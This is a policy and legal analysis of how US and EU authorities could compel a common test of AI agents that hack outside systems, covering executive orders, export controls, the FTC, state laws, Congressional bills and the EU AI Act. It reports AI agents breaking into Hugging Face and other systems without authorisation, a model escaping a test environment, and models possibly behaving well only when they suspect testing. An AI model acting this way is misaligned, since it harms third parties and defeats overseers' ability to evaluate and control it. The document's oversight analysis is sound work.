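The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, asked officials to design another voluntary arrangement. Trump could have told CAISI to work with an agency that has compulsory powers. Under the voluntary arrangement, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

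The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the arrangement covers. The order mentions NIST only as an agency to consult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

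Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not mention mandatory testing. But a president can only direct how officials use the powers they already have, and the order cites no statute that would let them require a test.

The benchmark also differs from the sample requirement in that it measures how well a model can hack when asked. The incidents of 2026 raised the question of whether a model will hack outsiders without being asked, and two equally skilled models could differ greatly on that.

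Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials finalised the cyber tests in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins. The administration had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites reports that the framework covers only closed models, asks companies to submit them when they are nearly ready for launch, and gives the review to a mix of officials with no single agency in charge. Covering only closed models would leave out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

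On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and, this time, Meta signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by the board. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The sample requirement covers the same subject. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An executive order signed the same day changed the government's official term for AI to "Super Intelligence" but did not add to CAISI's powers.

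In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump said it would reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement gave neither the task force nor CAISI authority to require a test.

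### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep industry ready for national emergencies. It required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, protection of model weights and results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The administration announced in January 2024 that it had begun demanding these reports. Commerce proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

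The legal basis was Title VII of the Act, which lets the president demand reports, take testimony and inspect a company's records and property. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Under the 2023 order, Commerce would have demanded the results of companies' red-team tests, which were to be based on guidance from NIST. This arrangement is closer to the sample requirement than anything in the 2026 order.

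Even so, the government demanded only test results. Until NIST's guidance was ready, companies had to report whatever relevant testing they had done, if any. To require an evaluation, the government would have to argue that "reports" include reports of experiments it wants done, or that a model is property it may inspect by running it. Ball and Frazier doubt that any part of the Act authorizes forced disclosure of a model. They read Title VII as a set of administrative provisions, useful for finding weak points in supply chains but a poor foundation for supervising an industry. They think courts would be even less likely to accept two other possible legal bases, the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act of 1934.

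A more inventive route is Title I, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. In theory, the government could use it to place a compulsory order for a test and pay for it. But Commerce's rules let a business turn down an order for a service it does not perform. Developers test their own models but don't sell testing as a service, so a court would have to decide whether the exception applied. The government would also have to link the test to national defence, which would be easier for hacking than for most other AI risks. Neither route would be permanent, because most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it.

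### Export controls, and two weeks without Mythos

The government's strongest intervention in 2026 used export law. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Amazon had warned the government that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

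On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". The whole directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

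In two weeks, the threat to Anthropic's sales had led to promises that no testing law required. Commerce could try the same method for the sample requirement by sending every American developer a letter and offering a licence only to those that ran the test. The developer would carry out new work chosen by the government, and refusing would cost far more than any fine under the Defense Production Act.

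The law may not support this. Letters of this kind privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and Commerce has often used them to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. For years Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that people who query Fable never see its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies train their own models on the answers and so gradually copy the technology. The essay finds this argument weak, because the rules exempt compiled software from the same restriction even though engineers can sometimes recover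 the source code from it.

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so the courts may never settle the point.

Even a lawful version would miss part of the industry. The rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, which would include published weights. They would not reach Moonshot either, because it does not export its models from the United States. Commerce also acted against only one company, although Anthropic said other developers' models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government would have learned more from giving all developers' models the same test than from banning two models.

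Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, although the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

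### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has much firmer authority to demand information. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

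In an investigation into unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The subpoenas could therefore produce transcripts of the summer's incidents, or internal tests that a developer chose not to publish.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is better suited to a whole industry. It lets the agency order companies to file special reports without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, asking how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC could ask all five American developers the same questions about agents that attack outside systems.

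The answers would show what each company had measured in its own way. The FTC can make companies do some new work for a report. In the 1970s it required about 450 large manufacturers to break down their sales and costs by line of business, even if they did not keep accounts that way, and a federal appeals court upheld the demand in 1978. But those companies were reorganizing figures about past business, and ordering a developer to run an experiment would stretch the meaning of "report" much further.

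The FTC can get new tests once it has won or settled a case. Its privacy settlements commonly require independent assessments every two years for 20 years. A settlement with OpenAI could in principle require a test for unauthorised actions, but it would bind only OpenAI and would come after a long investigation.

The FTC's advertising policy also puts indirect pressure on developers to test. The FTC has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for its factual claims before it makes them, so a developer that advertised its agents as safe without testing them would be taking a legal risk. It could avoid that risk by making a vaguer claim.

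### The government as a customer

A buyer can ask for almost any test, and federal agencies already require testing for the encryption modules they buy. NIST writes the security standard for these modules. A vendor that wants to sell to agencies pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module against that standard, and NIST and its Canadian partner check the result. The rule that agencies must buy validated products compels vendors to get tested, so NIST remains non-regulatory.

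CAISI could do the same for AI agents. It would write the test, approved laboratories would run it on every model offered to the government, and a developer that refused would lose federal sales. This would force companies to undergo new tests, all using the same method. Speed would be a problem, since encryption vendors have at times waited more than a year for validation, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

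A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum does not prescribe a test, but an agency could require one in a contract to check whether a model fits that description.

Many of the relevant companies want federal business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a condition of sale binds only companies that want to sell, and covers only the models they are selling. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security, but the company still released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within four months. Federal buyers would also have trouble demanding tests of a research model that nobody had offered them, and Moonshot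 has little prospect of federal sales to lose.

Courts also limit contract conditions that have little to do with the purchase. Several federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden's requirement that contractors have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. A requirement to test the model an agency is buying would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a requirement to test all of the company's models.

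### California and New York

States have gone further than the federal government in placing legal duties directly on frontier developers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, and that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state rules.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model of this kind, which most of the federal routes do not cover. The attorney general can seek penalties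 of up to $1 million per violation.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so most of the summer's break-ins would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

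New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It follows California's model after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

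Neither law prescribes a test. California expects a developer's framework to deal with models that get around human oversight, but the developer decides how to look for that behaviour. OpenAI could comply by running thousands of simulated break-ins, and Meta by relying on a written risk assessment.

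## Bills in Congress that would create a power to require tests

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department. A fourth would write CAISI into law but give it no power over companies.

A law can lead to an evaluation in several ways. It can impose a general duty to be evaluated, which leaves the method to the evaluator. It can let a regulator make a rule that requires one specific test for every covered developer, which is what the sample requirement needs. Or it can let the regulator order a single developer to be evaluated. The regulator could send identical orders to all the others, but it would have to justify each one.

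| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Under Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Commerce, partly through CAISI | None |
| What leads to an evaluation | Regular reviews, plus orders | A planned release | Planned internal or external use | A voluntary agreement |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private assessors | Independent assessors | Government staff inside the companies | The center |
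| Can the government block a release? | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Yes, every release needs approval | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | No |

### The FRONTIER Act: who sets the assessors' methods?

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the bill's supporters said Congress had to act "before the next major incident". The bill grew out of the sponsors' Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. Under that draft, CAISI would have licensed the outside assessors, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security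 license them instead.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers by size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report when it releases such a model. "Very large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, have the heaviest duties. Affiliated companies count towards both totals, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would probably qualify. Mistral and Moonshot are probably too small. The Under Secretary could not include them by lowering the thresholds, because section 3(f) only allows increases.

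Under the general duty in section 5(b), a very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence, to review how well it controls catastrophic risk. The assessor must report at least every six months and consider models that the company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

By default, assessors propose their own methods. An applicant for a licence submits a plan listing its benchmarks and metrics, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before the licence is granted. Two licensed assessors could still test for the same behaviour in ways that aren't comparable.

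Section 3(c)(3) could prevent this. It requires the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements for assessments" by regulation, and it does not rule out requiring every assessment to include one named test, with a fixed number of runs and a fixed computing limit. The lead assessor must certify that each assessment followed the regulations, so an assessor that skipped the test would risk its licence. The requirement would cover the five American companies as a class, and no incident would have to happen first.

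A developer could challenge such a rule because the bill defines an assessment as a "review" of the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, and a new experiment on a model is arguably more than a review. The government could reply that, under the bill, assessors would use benchmarks, have access to the company's systems and judge whether the models themselves are safe enough, and that these provisions make little sense unless assessors can test models. The government probably has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a few words to the definition.

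The test would also have to relate to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A test for unauthorised hacking should fit, because the definition covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The known break-ins of 2026 did far less harm than this, but the definition concerns what could happen.

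### An order to one company

Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check that the company has made recommended fixes, or to monitor "significant changes in risk", including after a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law counts it only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely have qualified. The Under Secretary could also cite AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the risk had changed, even though the simulation was not an incident.

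It would be harder to send Google an order because of something OpenAI's model did. The drug statute expressly lets the FDA rely on evidence about related drugs, but section 5(h) has no equivalent wording. Section 5(h) also doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary decide what an extra assessment contains. The safest approach would be to combine the two powers by naming the test in a regulation and then ordering each company to obtain an assessment by the same date.

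The bill also addresses who keeps the transcripts. It gives assessors access to unredacted records, requires the company and the assessor to keep the supporting materials for five years, and lets the government demand to see those materials.

### What refusal would cost, and when

A developer that ignored an order under section 5(h) would face a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a separate violation. A year of refusal could therefore cost $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that barely crosses the $5 billion threshold, but Google could easily afford it. The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the assessors' reports, could also ask for a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

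Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so refusing the test would not by itself take a model off the market. The government would need evidence of danger, and the company might be withholding that evidence. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a new drug because evidence of safety is missing.

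Before making the finding, the Secretary must apply to the developer any relevant methods the Secretary has published, so naming a test could add a step.

The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. Companies would then have up to a year to hire an assessor, starting on the day the first assessor with spare capacity got its licence. Even if that happened on the day the rules came out, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law (180 + 365 = 545 days). Orders under section 5(h) could come sooner, because they require only a licensed assessor to do the work.

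Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on independent assessors and is the least prescriptive of the three regulatory bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The lack of binding standards matters less for the sample requirement than it might seem, since developers would only have to run the test and report the result, not reach a particular score. Whether the regulator could name the test would still depend on what the revised bill allows it to require of an assessment.

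### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

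Schiff (2026) had explained his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had already failed on social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves, and that researchers were now losing control of AI agents.

A regulator that controls approval may not need a separate power to order tests. Like the FDA with its diabetes guidance, an AI regulator could announce that it expects every application to include results from a named test. Whether the sample requirement would allow this depends mainly on its clause about what evidence an application must contain. If the regulator can set that evidence, it could ask every applicant for the same test without waiting for an incident, and a developer that refused could not release its model. If each assessor chooses the evidence, the results may not be comparable.

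Requiring approval before release does little about models a company never intends to release. OpenAI would have had no reason to seek approval for the research model that broke into Hugging Face. In September Schiff also supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies and requiring this of all of them by law, which could cover internal models as well. A licensing rule might stop Moonshot from selling to American customers, but Americans could still download its weights from a site abroad.

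### The SAFE AI Act: the government does the testing

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act comes from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, and that an outsider should check this.

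Hashim and colleagues call this the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or publicly. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The bill would create a power to test, so it would achieve the aim of the sample requirement in a different way, by having government staff give every company's models the same test. But the government would need enough evaluators to keep up with every covered developer, and CAISI's present budget would cover only a small part of that work.

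The final text's definition of internal deployment will matter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal evaluations, when a company might reasonably say it had not yet deployed the model. If the definition excludes such evaluations, government testers could arrive too late to prevent a similar break-in.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that might have to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to look for such behaviour even without an order. Another provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI would need repeated tests of the same kind to check whether companies complied.

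The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had results for GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, so developers could release several generations of models before the first compulsory evaluation.

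### The Science Committee's bill: a center without powers

The House Science Committee's June bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for it. The center would have 180 days to define which frontier systems the law covers. The arrangement would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

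Under subsection (i), the director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", which rules out the sample requirement. Companies would enter agreements voluntarily, as they do now.

Subsection (e) of the bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company shares with the center to regulate the company's related activities. If OpenAI gave the center an alarming test result, California could not use the center's copy to regulate OpenAI's related activities. The state could still enforce its own reporting rules, because subsection (l) leaves existing duties to submit information unchanged.

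The restriction might help the center, which depends on companies' cooperation, by making them more willing to share bad results. It would also prevent a regulator created later from simply acting on what the center had learned.

The bill has some advantages for testing. The center's existence would no longer depend on the president, and its director could publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to publish information from that company. The Commerce Secretary could also commission a study of whether the center needs more authority.

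### Objections to the bills

One dispute is over whether anyone knows enough to prescribe a test. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensing private assessors, rather than paying CAISI to run the tests, on the grounds that adequate tests "don't exist yet". Licensing would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small organisations and whatever access they can negotiate. A lack of adequate tests is a good reason not to write a test into a statute, but a weaker reason to deny a regulator the power to name one, at least for unauthorised actions, since AISI and Anthropic have both built simulations that produce them. The regulator would have to be able to replace the test quickly, but the July FRONTIER text requires every new regulation to go through the usual federal process of public notice and comment.

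Many safety groups want the government to have a larger role. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these requests. The FRONTIER Act would require audits but would not set binding federal standards.

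Others still thought FRONTIER was worth supporting. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the July version "a good bill" and saw federal third-party evaluation as a way to build capacity.

Industry critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft and to its demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

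Disagreement over preempting state AI laws has changed the bills more than any other issue. The June draft would have overridden some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI thought that the draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

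In July the sponsors cut preemption back to three specific functions and left states free to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, to endorse the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still criticised the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

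By December, none of the three regulatory bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". If one of the bills became law, developers could face a federal test as well as a California test, if California ever prescribed one.

### A new Congress in January

None of the four bills is law. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says the sponsors are seeking comments on the text.

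Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the House and decide which bills its committees take up, which should help Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer get hearings. A bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so Republican support will matter. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

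The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers may therefore have auditors before Congress decides what those auditors should test.

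## How far the EU AI Office can test every model itself

The SAFE AI Act would give US government staff a right to test frontier models. The EU AI Office has had such a right since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. The rules bind "providers", the Act's term for companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, have extra duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

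### Questions first, then a test

The powers come from four articles of the Act, cited here from the European Commission's online edition: *Article 91* on demands for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 90* on warnings from scientists and *Article 101* on fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

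A developer that replies that it has no results may then face a test. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

1. The Office wants to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, and the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. The Office wants to investigate risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category.

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate those models themselves. If a provider had no results on agents that attack outsiders, the Office could not tell whether the provider had assessed that risk properly, so it could use the first ground to run its own test.

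The second ground requires neither an incident nor an earlier request for information. The Office can use it after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. Article 92 singles out the alert only as an example, so the Office can also act on its own suspicion. The sample requirement fits under both loss of control and cyber offence, which the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists among the systemic risks that providers must address.

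The Office must consult the AI Board, on which every EU country has a seat, before it evaluates a model. The Board can't veto an evaluation, but its members can object. France, for example, could argue that Mistral's models do not need testing.

### As much access as an employee has

Article 92 gives little detail on what access means, mentioning APIs (the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model), source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It adopted the regulation on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

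The regulation allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. They can have all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The provider must ensure that no technical or other restriction seriously hinders the evaluation. The Office could therefore insist on a version without the usual filters, which AISI gets only if the developer agrees.

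Access to a model's internal workings would help with the sample requirement. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested and, unlike Anthropic's newer models, not mention its suspicion. Evaluators who can examine its internal state are more likely to notice this than those who see only its answers.

The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider could find the test in its logs and train its next model to pass it. AISI has no legal right to such secrecy when it tests a model on a company's computers.

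Each access decision must include a deadline. The regulation sets no minimum period, but the provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation, so a provider can't decide on its own to hand over a model too late for proper testing.

A provider's objection that the Act never mentions weights would seem weak, because "appropriate technical means" is broad and some tests are impossible without weights. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Uuk (2026) welcomed the legal certainty the draft provided but recommended seven changes.

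### What refusing access can cost

Article 101 caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a provider fails to give access for an evaluation, breaks the Act's other rules or supplies misleading information. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

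*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a Lawfare article, mistakenly gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access or information. Article 101 has no such tier. The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which sets fines for companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify products, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains.

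The difference is large for a company like Google. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the highest fine it could impose in 2026 would be:

$403 billion × 0.03 ≈ $12.1 billion

At the mistaken rate of 1%, it would be about $4 billion. The €15 million minimum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03).

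An actual fine would probably be much smaller, because the Commission must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and keep the amount proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so it is unclear whether the Commission could charge a provider for each day it refused access, as the FRONTIER Act would allow in the United States.

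Fines also take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The model that the Office wanted to test could be obsolete by the time the Commission imposes a fine.

The implementing regulation provides for interim measures. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

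A refusal to give access could count as an infringement, because Article 92 obliges providers to give it. But a refusal would not show that the model was urgently dangerous, so the Commission would need other evidence to justify an interim order. AISI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks, might be enough for an order against that model. Such evidence might not exist for a developer whose models nobody outside the company had tested.

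The interim power may also face a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under clauses that let it set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that stopping sales goes well beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Seven evaluations at once

Article 92 does not require the Office to evaluate models one at a time, so it could start evaluations of every systemic-risk model on the same day. It could write one test in Inspect, AISI's free evaluation program, and run it on each model with the same tasks, computing limit and scoring.

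The Office would be using a power to run tests rather than to order them, but the results would still serve most of the purpose of the sample requirement.

Legally, however, these would be separate evaluations using the same test. Article 92 refers to the "model concerned", and every request for access must state its purpose and reasons. The Office could easily justify requests to some of the seven developers, but would have more trouble with others.

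| Developer | Reasons the Office could give |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Break-ins by their own agents, and AISI's test results |
| Google and Meta | Break-ins during exercises run by Irregular |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3's escape from a test environment |
| xAI and Mistral | Incidents involving comparable models, or inadequate answers to a request for information |

EU courts check the Commission's reasons. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demands for information from several cement makers in a competition case because its explanations were too vague and generic. EU courts could annul the AI Office's demands on the same grounds if it sent seven developers the same letter saying only that AI agents had become dangerous.

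Unlike US drug law, the AI Act has no clause that lets the regulator cite evidence about related products, but it doesn't forbid such evidence. In a request to xAI, the Office could explain that models from several companies have attacked real systems, that xAI's models have similar abilities, and that no published results show xAI's models behaving differently. This would probably justify investigating a systemic risk, since an investigation is meant to find out whether the risk exists. No court has yet ruled on the question.

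The Office could strengthen its case by first asking all seven companies what they know about unauthorised actions by their agents. A poor answer would give the Office grounds to evaluate that company's model. But if the Office relied on this approach alone, a company with thorough internal results could argue that its information was sufficient and no test was needed. That would weaken the comparison, because the Office would be comparing that company's own figures with official ones.

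Each company could separately challenge in court the Commission decision requiring access to its model. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, though the company can ask the court to suspend it. One lawsuit would therefore not necessarily delay the disputed evaluation or the evaluations of other companies' models.

### About forty people

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament. If everyone in the unit worked only on testing and was assigned to one of seven developers, each team would have about six people. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the unit and does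 not have to enforce a law.

Preparing for a first check would take more work than doing the 140 or so runs it needs. The Office would have to arrange access to seven companies' systems and guard against theft of any model weights it received. It would also have to contain the agents better than AISI did.

Christoph considers the Office badly understaffed for its duties under the Act. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, added to the Office's work by making it responsible for AI products that companies build on their own models and for AI within very large online platforms.

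Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and panel member, to advise on model testing and other scientific work.

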